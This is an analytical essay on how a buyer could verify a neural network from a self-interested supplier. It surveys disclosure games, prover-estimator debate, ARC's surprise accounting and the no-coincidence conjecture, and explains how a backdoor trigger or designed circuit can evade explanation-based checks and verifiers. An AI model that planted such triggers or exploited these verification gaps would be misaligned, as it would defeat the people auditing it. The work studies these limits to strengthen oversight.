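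*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can verify a claim with a demonstration. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, then in equilibrium the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

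Suppose that suppliers have breach probabilities of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, in equal numbers, and that each knows its own figure and can prove it. If none disclosed, buyers would assume the average, 5%, so every supplier below 5% would do better by disclosing. The remaining suppliers would then average 7.5%, so those at 5%, 6% and 7% would disclose too. That would leave 8%, 9% and 10%, with an average of 9%, so the suppliers at 8% would also benefit from disclosing. Eventually only the suppliers at 10% would stay silent, and buyers could infer their figure from their silence. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) calls this the "unravelling" prediction of disclosure theory.

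In Milgrom's sales model, disclosure starts with the best supplier proving that it is the best. But the supplier of a sound neural network would have to prove that nothing in the weights supports a damaging argument, and the absence of structure is very hard to prove. It can only say that it found nothing, and a supplier that found a flaw and kept quiet can say the same.

The counterparty also doesn't know what the supplier has found. Jiang (2025), in *Disclosure models*, notes that when investors give a silent manager the benefit of the doubt, managers with sufficiently bad news can withhold it, even though the investors remain sceptical. Some made-up numbers show how this might work in a sale. Suppose that 20% of networks have a serious flaw, that suppliers discover half of these flaws, and that half of all suppliers report what they discover. A flawed network then comes without a warning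 75% of the time, and a sound one always does. Given no warning, the probability of a flaw is

(0.2 × 0.75)/(0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16%.

The buyer becomes slightly more confident when the supplier reports nothing. Even a fully rational buyer can't distinguish a supplier that conceals a flaw from an honest one that has nothing to report.

Scepticism works much better when the counterparty decides what a complete answer would look like. In the example with 100 signals, the counterparty could demand the covariance of all 4,950 pairs and treat every missing one as 0.04, the worst value possible. If the supplier handed over only its 1,000 favourable pairs, the estimated variance would be 20 + 2 × 3,950 × 0.04 = 336 and the breach probability about 5%. Full disclosure would bring that down to 0.13%, so the supplier would rather disclose. This works only if the list is short enough for the supplier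 to complete. With 170 billion entries, even an honest supplier would leave most of them blank, and a counterparty that assumed the worst about each would reject every network.

Competition between interested parties can make up for some of what the reader doesn't know. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that a decision-maker may not need this competition to bring out all the relevant information, as conventional wisdom holds, if they are strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. For a decision-maker without these qualities, competition is not generally sufficient, though it is more likely to work when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

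The two debaters arguing over the infinite sum had completely opposed interests, and the estimate still went to 59. This doesn't contradict Milgrom and Roberts, because the debaters could never finish presenting the evidence and the estimator added up whatever it had received when they stopped. An auditor arguing against a supplier about a large network would probably also run out of time before running out of arguments. The counterparty would then have to judge what each side had not yet presented.

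### Prover-estimator debate

A debate might work better if one side had to produce the estimate and lost money when it was inaccurate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol along these lines. The protocol is intended for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly, so applying it between a supplier and a counterparty is an extrapolation.

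Obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that nobody can locate, are a problem closely related to cherry-picking. In earlier forms of AI debate, one system answers a question and breaks its case into smaller claims, its opponent picks a claim to challenge, and they continue until a person can judge what is left. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an obfuscated argument. For example, suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor of x. Both debaters can quickly check that x isn't prime, so they know at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, they would have to factor x, and no efficient way to do that is known.

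In the new protocol, one system, the prover, answers the question and splits its case into a small number of subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the false claim and instead gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true. (This estimator is a debater, unlike the fixed program that evaluates heuristic arguments.) The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. The estimator assigns probabilities to the new pieces, which imply a probability for the subclaim they came from. If the implied probability differs from the earlier one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the implied probability. The prover also receives a reward at the start that depends on how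 closely the estimator's initial probability agrees with the prover's answer.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while being certain that one is false, and so reject the prover's overall claim with certainty. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator's 90% is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error there is about 0.01. The protocol rewards the prover in proportion to the size of these errors, so the prover can gain almost nothing from them.

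Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, which depend on a number ρ and on the number of rounds d. An honest prover that can answer all its own subclaims, and whose argument is stable in a sense that ρ measures, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. For a dishonest prover, there is always some estimator that holds its average payoff to

(the fraction of questions it answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + η,

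where η is a margin that can be made small by giving the estimator more computing power. A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore expect little more than 60% of what an honest one is sure of. The computing power grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

In a ρ-stable argument, small errors in the subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. Overturning the majority requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the original theorem, caused by defining stability through conditional probabilities. If there is no stable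 argument, a dishonest prover still can't gain by lying, but an honest one may lose even though it is right.

This is a problem for the claim that a counterparty would most like to settle. Suppose the supplier argues that the agent will deliver because none of ten parts of the network contains anything that would make it keep the money. One bad part would make the conclusion false, so ρ is 10, the number of parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds, before it yields a useful signal. With five rounds, an argument like the one about the drug needs about 1,000 debates, and the one about the ten parts needs about 100,000. The second figure is no better than picking subclaims at random.

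Unlike heuristic estimators, the protocol's estimator can account for how the prover selects its claims. The soundness proof first fixes the prover's strategy, then constructs an estimator that can query that strategy as often as it needs. In practice, this would require a major concession from the supplier, which would have to commit to a particular system for producing explanations and let the counterparty run that system on other questions. If the supplier adapted its strategy after seeing how the counterparty makes its estimates, the guarantee would no longer apply.

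The proof also gives the counterparty no usable estimator, because it constructs one by repeated corrections that each require the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure. They show that a reasonably small estimator exists and hope that training will find something close to it.

It also isn't clear that the theorem covers questions about breach probabilities. It applies to yes-or-no questions whose correct answer has a checkable proof, whether that answer is yes or no, and some steps of the proof may rest on human judgement. "Is the breach probability below one in a million?" is a yes-or-no question, but if the answer had a proof of manageable length for a large network, the counterparty would need a heuristic explanation less.

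Even for questions that qualify, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that the payoffs reward a prover for being right on average across a distribution of questions, not that the judge can tell who is right in each debate. That is enough for a developer who trains a system on thousands of questions. But the counterparty needs the answer to a single question about one network, and a supplier that can choose which network to offer can look for one on which the debate gives the wrong answer.

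## Surprise accounting when the supplier also chose the network

A supplier that can pick among many explanations needs to be charged for the choice. ARC has a way to do this, which it calls surprise accounting. It scores an explanation in bits, where an event of probability q has a surprise of log₂(1/q), so that calling a fair coin toss correctly is worth one bit. The score has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

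The surprise of the explanation is, roughly, the number of things about the network that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to fit. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who accepts the explanation. Both are measured in bits, so they can be added, and a lower total is better. ARC compares the first to the length of a proof and the second to the looseness of the proof's bound, though those two quantities don't share a unit.

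### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. The inputs feed two trees, each made of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered along the wires, and a final gate combines the two trees' outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

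The easiest thing to notice is that the last gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, which brings the total to

1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, and in the other seven pairs either both wires have one or neither does. Paired wires therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. Until someone finds a pattern in the AND and OR gates, each gate is as likely to match its counterpart as to differ from it. Differing gates preserve the correlation and matching gates destroy it, so it halves at every layer and reaches −0.125 at the last gate. This raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.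 The 15 pairs cost 15 bits, on top of the 1 bit for the OR gate:

16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

That is a lot of work to save 0.08 bits, but it pays off at the next step. Wherever the top half has an AND gate the bottom half has an OR gate, and the reverse, which costs 7 more bits for the seven pairs. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is then the exact negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so nothing remains to be explained, and the total is

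23 + 0 = 23 bits.

ARC doesn't expect an even better explanation, barring a fluke, because it knows how the circuit was made. The designer chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form, and joined the two halves with an OR gate. ARC generally tests whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Here the designer had to get 15 pairs of wires, seven pairs of gates and one last gate right, which is 23 binary choices.

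ARC notes that the score resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models of a dataset. Halved and converted to bits, the criterion is

(k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/L),

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of data points, and L the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. The principle of minimum description length is similar, and favours the model that minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data encoded with its help.

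But these methods choose a model, whereas surprise accounting is used to look for the reason a given network behaves as it does. Minimum description length, applied to the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, would replace the circuit with something like "x₁ or not x₁". That doesn't help a buyer, because the supplier's network will handle the sale, not a simpler network that matches it on the recorded inputs.

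### What the score does to a cherry-picked list

Surprise accounting handles at least one of the supplier's tricks well. The supplier of the agent with 100 internal signals listed 1,000 negative covariances and left out the positive ones. Suppose the buyer has run 1,000 test sales without a breach. With no covariances listed, the estimated breach probability is 0.13%, which is correct, and the clean record has a surprise of about 2 bits. The supplier's list removes those 2 bits. But each of its 1,000 entries could have been positive or negative, so specifying them takes 1,000 bits, and the empty explanation has a much lower total surprise.

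Privately trying many explanations doesn't help the supplier much either, if both sides have agreed beforehand how to write explanations in bits. Only 1,024 explanations can be written in 10 bits. A supplier that searches all of them for a lucky fit can expect to gain about 10 bits from luck, but the 10 bits already counted for the explanation's length offset that gain.

A supplier that trained the network can leave the explanation honest and put the trick in the weights.

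### From one in a million to much less

Someone had checked all 256 inputs of the circuit before the explaining began. A counterparty can't do that, so it would have to start from a weaker fact and hope that the explanation takes it further. The argument would go like this:

- The counterparty tests about three million orders without a breach, and concludes that breaches are rarer than one in a million.
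- It finds the explanation of this fact that has the lowest total surprise. To measure surprise it uses a reference class, a stated distribution from which it treats the network as a random draw.
- The total surprise matches the optimisation that went into the network, so there is no better explanation left to find.
- The explanation gives the reason the network delivers, and from that reason the counterparty can work out a breach probability far below one in a million.

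This works for the circuit. Suppose someone knew only that it outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, or at least 254 of the 256. The explanation that mentions only the OR gate would then score about 95 bits. The 23-bit explanation is still far better, and it implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, includes a 10-parameter network that is meant to pick the smaller of two numbers but sometimes fails. To decide, it computes a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions the network is always right. In the other two it would always be right only if a₀ and a₁ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so it gives the wrong answer on a thin wedge of inputs, about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000. The measured error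 rate is very close to that, and finding it by testing would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

The explanation takes 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation done in training.

This is encouraging, but the networks are tiny. ARC more or less understands one with 32 parameters, but despite substantial effort it has not explained the 95.3% accuracy of one with 432. For small transformers, Hilton reports that using a network's internals to estimate rare outputs worked better than naive sampling but worse than better methods that look only at inputs and outputs.

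### The choice of reference class

The OR gate counted as 1 bit because ARC considered only AND and OR gates and treated them as equally likely. If a gate could compute any of the 16 possible functions of two bits, noticing an OR would take 4 bits, and the full explanation would take about 47 bits instead of 23. ARC researchers acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, and they have not found a principled way to make it. The choice makes little difference for this circuit, because 47 bits is much less than the roughly 110 bits that would remain after noticing only the OR gate.

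When a network is for sale, the choice of reference class can decide the outcome. A supplier might propose the class of all networks that its own training process produces, and claim that every one of them delivers on its commitment. Because the supplier has built the conclusion into this class, a network that delivers is unsurprising relative to it, and an empty explanation gets a perfect score.

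A sceptical counterparty would want a class that includes rigged networks, but then it has to estimate how common they are. The buyer who put the chance of fraud at 2% had only a general opinion of suppliers to base that number on. Surprise accounting can use such an estimate but doesn't help the counterparty make one.

### What a rare breach costs in bits

Suppose the two sides do agree on a reference class. If an explanation implies a breach probability of p, the surprise of N clean test sales is

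N log₂(1/(1 − p)).

For a million sales and a breach probability of one in a billion, this is about 0.0014 bits.

Suppose the supplier has trained the agent to keep the money without delivering when it sees a trigger, which appears in one order in a billion. The counterparty compares two explanations of the million clean sales. One omits the trigger and implies that the agent always delivers, while the other correctly describes the trigger. The correct explanation fits the record slightly worse, by 0.0014 bits, because it predicts a small chance of a breach that did not occur. Specifying which one order in a billion is the trigger adds about log₂(10⁹) ≈ 30 bits. The correct explanation therefore scores about 30 bits higher in total, and anyone choosing the lowest score will reject it.

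A longer record helps only once it is long enough to contain a breach. If the explanation omits the trigger, that breach counts as a one-in-a-billion accident and adds about 30 bits to the explanation's score, so describing the trigger becomes worthwhile. But the counterparty would need to run about a billion test sales before it could expect to see one breach, and seeing the breach would already reveal the problem. For an isolated trigger like this, the lowest-scoring explanation therefore gives no earlier warning than the tests.

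It would help if the trigger relied mainly on machinery that the agent also needs for honest sales, because the explanation would then already include most of the trigger's description. But a supplier that designs the trigger has no reason to build it that way, and may even be able to hide it cryptographically.

ARC researchers have also suggested explaining the network's average performance first, and then adjusting the explanation to concentrate on the rare event. A buyer knows which event that is, but a trigger this rare has almost no effect on average performance, so nearly all of the explanation of the event would have to come from the adjustment. ARC has also been considering objectives other than surprise for estimating such rare events.

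### How much selection went into the network

The completeness test might catch the trigger when the score misses it. If the supplier used 30 bits of optimisation to install the trigger, those bits should appear as a gap between the optimisation applied and the surprise accounted for. In *AlgZoo*, ARC uses the same comparison to define a full understanding as an estimate with as few bits of total surprise as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

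ARC could make the comparison for its circuit because ARC had built the circuit. A counterparty doesn't know how the supplier selected the network, and can only use the number of bits in the weights as an upper limit on the selection. That limit is loose even for the 10-parameter network, where 32 bits per parameter gives 320 bits, compared with the 40 that the explanation accounts for. For an agent with a billion 16-bit parameters, the limit is 16 billion bits, and 30 bits for a trigger would be too few to notice.

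The supplier can also cheat without building anything. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a training procedure that tries random candidates until it finds an unlucky one, whose average output is much higher than its structure would suggest. Someone who watches the procedure can see that the network is unlucky, but can only assert this to others, not prove it with a short explanation.

To put numbers on this, suppose that there are 10,000 possible orders and that every network in some class breaches on each order with probability 1%, independently. The supplier generates a million of these networks and offers the worst, which will have a breach probability of about 1.5%. An explanation that gives 1%, and adds that the network has no further structure, describes the class correctly and is still wrong by half about this network. (With only 10,000 orders, a buyer could expose it by running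 them all.)

ARC is willing to let the estimator trust such assertions. In the version of the plan ARC mainly has in mind, a known procedure builds the explanation as the network trains, and the accuracy guarantee covers that procedure's average result. Checking the assertions would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice. A counterparty that receives both the network and the explanation from the supplier has no such guarantee and can't feasibly run the check.

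### Explaining the parts that matter

A former ARC researcher has raised a broader objection. Whoever searches for an explanation has limited computing power, so the score has to guide the search to the right places. Some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and an explanation should include this as a brute fact. But an explanation is useless for finding deception if the score also allows it to include, as a brute fact, that the model behaves well whenever a test requires it.

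Demanding deeper explanations everywhere fails too. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't connect the two. A score that rewarded the connection would make the search rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, even though the model didn't use that theory in its decisions. The search could waste effort on countless other facts in the same way. The score therefore has to make the search explain hidden scheming, which is irrelevant to how well the model performs in training, without making it explain other irrelevant details. The researcher knew of no score that does this.

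One reply to him was that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step, somehow learns "Obama" as a separate fact and falling fruit as a general rule, without anyone specifying which is which. A score that made the same trade-offs would accept as brute facts only those that training learns that way, and deception would not be among them. He was not persuaded, because training can learn a good model of the world and still produce a schemer. Copying its trade-offs therefore does not ensure that the explanation covers the scheming.

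In 2026 ARC said instead that its plan no longer needs to allocate capacity in this way. It now wants a single explanation of the whole network, about as long as the network itself, from which an estimator can answer typical questions about the network's behaviour. The explanation leaves out unstructured details, which the estimator handles by computing for longer. ARC allows brute facts only about the data that the network receives from outside. It used to worry that it might have to accept a chess program's valuation of the queen as a brute fact, because it might then have to accept "the model tells the truth" as one too. It now expects to predict from the program's internals how much less often the program wins after losing its queen.

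This answers the objection in principle. It helps a buyer less, because ARC adds that a very specific question may need extra advice, about as many bits as it takes to specify the question. Asking how the agent handles one particular order in a billion takes about 30 bits to specify, and the supplier knows which order to ask about. The plan is also far from working. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director concedes that nobody can yet predict from the internals of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

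### When the score would give a bound

A low score does not by itself limit the breach probability. A counterparty that also knows how strongly the supplier selected the network can use the score to derive a limit by a simple counting argument.

Let the reference class contain M equally likely networks. An explanation that costs S bits fits M/2^S of them. Let q be the average breach probability among those that fit. The supplier has applied B bits of selection, meaning that its procedure was equally likely to end in any of M/2^B networks, and all of these fit the explanation. At worst, every breach among the fitting networks is concentrated in the ones that the supplier could have ended with. The breach probabilities of the fitting networks add up to qM/2^S, so the average over the supplier's networks is at most

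(qM/2^S)/(M/2^B) = 2^(B − S) × q.

Each bit of selection that the explanation leaves unaccounted for can double the risk. If q is one in a billion and the buyer's threshold is one in a million, the buyer can tolerate just under 10 such bits. With 30, which is enough to single out one order in a billion, the bound rises above 1 and is useless. For a given amount of selection, an explanation with a lower surprise score weakens the bound unless it also lowers q, because it leaves more of the selection unexplained. The buyer should want a score that matches the selection, and can check this only if it knows B.

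It also needs an estimator that gets q right on average for the reference class. This now looks possible for some random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for making this estimate in untrained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. The reference class is not in dispute there because the weights are random draws from a known distribution. Trained networks are harder. The Alignment Research Center says in its research overview that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem with learned structure, and warns that training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people and "quite possibly to fool us."

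In one kind of deal, the counterparty can put a figure on the supplier's selection. Suppose a neutral party has published 1,000 networks, and the supplier has picked one without changing it. However cleverly the supplier chose, its choice used at most log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits. The chosen network's breach probability is at most the sum of the probabilities for all 1,000 networks, which is 1,000 times their average. If a trustworthy estimate puts that average at one in 100 billion, the chosen network's breach probability is at most one in 100 million. When the supplier trained the network itself, the only comparable figure is the number of bits in the weights, unless someone the counterparty trusts watched the training.

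## Whether a kept promise must have a short explanation

Someone who watches the training can catch a supplier that cheats, but an honest supplier may still be unable to convince the buyer. Even if its agent delivers on every order, there might not be an explanation short enough to hand over and easy enough to check.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that no outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens without a reason. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, for example, someone should be able to point out something that makes this unsurprising, even if nobody could prove it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this idea into a precise conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

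The conjecture concerns reversible circuits. These turn 3n bits into 3n bits, and every gate is invertible, so two different inputs never produce the same output. A circuit C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros has an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a verifier V that takes a circuit and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the length of what it reads), and meets two conditions:

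- For every circuit with the property P, V accepts some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice string at all.

ARC's setup does not involve a buyer or seller, but it is easy to restate in those terms. Let the inputs that end in n zeros be the orders, and let an output that ends in n zeros mean that the agent keeps the money. Then P means that the agent never breaches, and the advice string is the supplier's explanation.

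### Luck and structure

Suppose that a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) orders, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of a breach, so one expects 2^n breaches. The chance of none is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires and 1,048,576 orders, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of a breach. The expected number of breaches is 1,024, and the chance of none is about 10^(−445).

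Circuits with the property are far more common than that, because structure can produce it. ARC's example is a circuit that negates every bit, but negating a single wire is enough. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers, in which each gate acts on three wires and computes one of the 8! = 40,320 invertible functions of three bits. One in 35 of these functions either copies or negates a given wire, whatever is on the other two. Suppose that all 100 gates along one of the last ten wires copy or negate it, and that an odd number of them negate it. A 0 on that wire then always comes out as a 1, so a breach is impossible. For a given wire the chance of this is about 10^(−155), some 10^290 times the chance that a circuit has the property by luck. The explanation is also short, since the advice string identifies the wire and the verifier checks 100 gates.

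This fits what Neyman, who works at ARC, reports from experiments with small reversible circuits. When ARC picked random circuits that had the property, the reason was obvious from looking at them. Whether this holds for large circuits is an open question.

The first condition applies to every circuit with the property, including any that have it by luck. At n = 10, specifying one of ARC's random circuits takes roughly 21,000 bits, while a probability of e^(−1,024) is only about 1,500 bits of surprise, so a huge number of possible circuits should have the property by luck. At n = 20, specifying a circuit takes about 186,000 bits, but having the property by luck is about 1.5 million bits of surprise, so there should be no lucky circuits. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows, so lucky exceptions at small n don't refute it.

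### Versions that ARC dropped

ARC started with triangles in random graphs, where the principle holds. When a graph has far too many triangles to be a coincidence, a fast verifier can use a short advice string to recognize that something is unusual. Others extended the result to polygons and to permanents, which are sums of products taken from a table of numbers. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC explains that these settings turned out to be too simple to be interesting.

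The first version for circuits was closer to what a buyer wants to know. It concerned circuits that take n bits and output a single bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. ARC dropped this version for two reasons. First, some of the most natural ways of drawing random circuits mostly produce circuits with a constant output, so an output that is always 1 is no coincidence. Second, a verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs, and accept if every output was 1, which meets both conditions whenever random circuits have varied outputs. This check gives a buyer no more assurance than a clean test record, and an agent that breaches on one order in a billion would pass it.

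ARC then tried circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because an all-zero output would be too rare to find, but the trouble with constant circuits remained. Reversible circuits can't be constant. (The choice of gates still matters. A Toffoli gate flips one bit when two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends all zeros to all zeros. No such circuit has the property P, and a verifier that rejects everything would satisfy the conjecture.)

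### A certificate for the wrong circuits

The first condition helps an honest supplier by guaranteeing that an acceptable explanation exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. It also covers only agents that never breach. The conjecture therefore guarantees nothing for a supplier whose agent breaches on one order in a billion, even though that rate may be well below the buyer's threshold.

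The second condition should worry a counterparty, who wants the check to be sound, meaning that it accepts no false claims, whoever submits them. Under the conjecture, V need only reject most circuits drawn at random, and an adversary's circuit is not drawn at random. ARC acknowledges that its condition is weaker than the soundness of a proof verifier, and describes acceptable advice as compelling evidence that the property "may be true".

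It is weak enough to allow a shortcut that an ARC researcher mentions in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*. V could begin by counting the gates of each type and flag any circuit whose proportions are unlike those of a random one as possibly structured, which in the conjecture's terms means accepting it. This would barely affect whether V meets the second condition, since random circuits rarely have odd proportions. But a supplier with a dishonest circuit could skew its proportions by adding thousands of gates that do nothing, and V would accept it.

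A buyer could refuse to use such a lazy verifier, but ARC has another example that probably applies to every verifier. Take a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Whether it breaches depends only on the middle n bits. These have 2^n possible values, each with a 2^(−n) chance of a breach, so the expected number of breaching values is one, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit in that 37%. If the only advice anyone can give for these circuits is that the first n bits are unchanged, the same advice works for the other 63%, where the claim is false.

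A supplier could guarantee a breach on a chosen value of the middle bits. It would run the circuit on that value and add NOT gates at the end so that the last n bits of that output become zeros. The supplier can merge the NOT gates into the last layer, where they look like any others, and submit the usual advice about the untouched bits.

A construction of ARC's can turn the buyer's question into one about P, even though the agent in the sale isn't a reversible circuit. Let D(x) be 1 if the agent breaches on the n-bit order x, and 0 otherwise. The construction uses a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. It leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros only if the agent breaches on x. So the circuit has the property P if and only if the agent never breaches.

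A random circuit almost never leaves its first 2n bits unchanged. A verifier could therefore accept every circuit built in this way, whether the agent is honest or dishonest, and still reject 99% of random circuits. So the conjecture could be true without giving the buyer a way to tell honest agents from dishonest ones.

Even for random circuits, acceptance is poor evidence that the property holds, because V may wrongly accept up to 1% of them. If as many as one random circuit in a billion had the property, which is surely a large overestimate, false acceptances could outnumber true ones by ten million to one.

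### Raising the 99%

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and one ARC researcher suspects it could be much closer to 100%. A participant in the discussion then found a way to raise it, given an extra assumption.

The method uses V's false acceptances, which are circuits that lack the property P but for which V accepts some advice. That advice, together with an input that breaches, proves that a circuit is a false acceptance. By a standard result in complexity theory, there is then an efficient translation f that turns any circuit C into another circuit f(C), such that f(C) lacks P if and only if C is a false acceptance. The new verifier requires acceptable advice for both C and f(C). If C has P, so does f(C), and an honest supplier can provide both strings. If C is a false acceptance, f(C) lacks P, so the new verifier wrongly accepts C only if V also wrongly accepts advice for f(C).

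The extra assumption is that this second chance is worth something. There must be some fixed fraction δ such that, in every round, a suitable translation lets the verifier catch at least that share of the remaining false acceptances. After m rounds the error rate is then at most

0.01 × (1 − δ)^m.

With δ = 10%, it takes 88 rounds to get from 1% to one in a million.

The assumption could easily fail, because the circuits that fool V have some structure in common, and the translation might preserve it. Hilton finds the stronger conjecture plausible but doesn't see why the assumption should hold. V's running time is also a problem. If each translation squares the size of the circuit, the bound on V's running time is squared in every round, and after 88 rounds its exponent is about 3 × 10^26 times the original. The bound is still polynomial, but far too large for V to be run in practice.

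A higher percentage would help against a supplier that only picks among random circuits. If V errs on 1% of them, a supplier that draws a few hundred can expect to find some with a false certificate. If V errs on one in a billion, a thousand draws have at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. But these odds don't apply to a supplier that designs its circuit. It needs only one exception, and at n = 20, an error rate of one in a trillion still leaves room for about 2^(186,000 − 40) of them.

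To rule out every exception, the error rate would have to be smaller than one divided by the number of circuits. Hilton points out that a verifier this accurate would still run in polynomial time if its running time grew only in proportion to the logarithm of one over the error rate. At that error rate, the logarithm would be about as large as the number of bits in the circuit.

If such a verifier existed, NP would equal coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. "Does this agent ever breach?" is in NP, because one breaching order proves a "yes". If NP = coNP, every "no" to this question would have a short proof too. Most complexity theorists think NP and coNP are different, and so does ARC. If they are right, every verifier that satisfies the conjecture accepts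 some false claims.

### Who doubts the conjecture

An ARC researcher who has discussed the conjecture with several professors of theoretical computer science says many people in the field think it is false. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one critic cites Stephen Wolfram's view that many facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. Some true statements have only absurdly long proofs, and the critic expects heuristic arguments to have the same problem.

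ARC's side replies that most such facts aren't surprising. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time, there are about 1,000 such possibilities, and around ten should occur by chance. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to expect anywhere among all the cases considered. This seems a good answer to the worry about luck, but it doesn't show that every structure that produces the property has a short description that V can check. ARC can avoid this problem by letting V accept anything with suspicious structure, though the more it relies on this, the less useful the conjecture is to a buyer.

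The conjecture seems to have been neither proved nor disproved as of October 2026. If the property is as rare as everyone expects, the conjecture follows from NP = coNP. Disproving it would then also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in complexity theory. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. It still hopes to find a particular verifier that probably works. Its later *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also deals with random problems, not ones that an adversary designed.

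Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) come closest to a version for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they show when a network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs. The activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input, must be nonlinear and average zero over normally distributed inputs. Of two common activation functions, tanh meets these conditions, but ReLU does so only after a shift.

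They then propose a conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, where the surprising property is that no input made of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. There are 2^n such inputs, each with a 2^(−n) chance of an all-negative output, so a random network should have one all-negative output on average, and about 37% of random networks should have none by chance. No verifier can accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks, so the conjecture's numbers need adjusting. Looking at only half of the outputs would fix this, because the expected number of all-negative results would rise to 2^(n/2).

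Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They regard ARC's original conjecture as a measure of how well methods that look inside a model can do in the average case, and note that in the worst case someone can scramble a model cryptographically. A supplier that builds its own network chooses which of these cases the buyer faces.

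## Trigger conditions hidden in the weights

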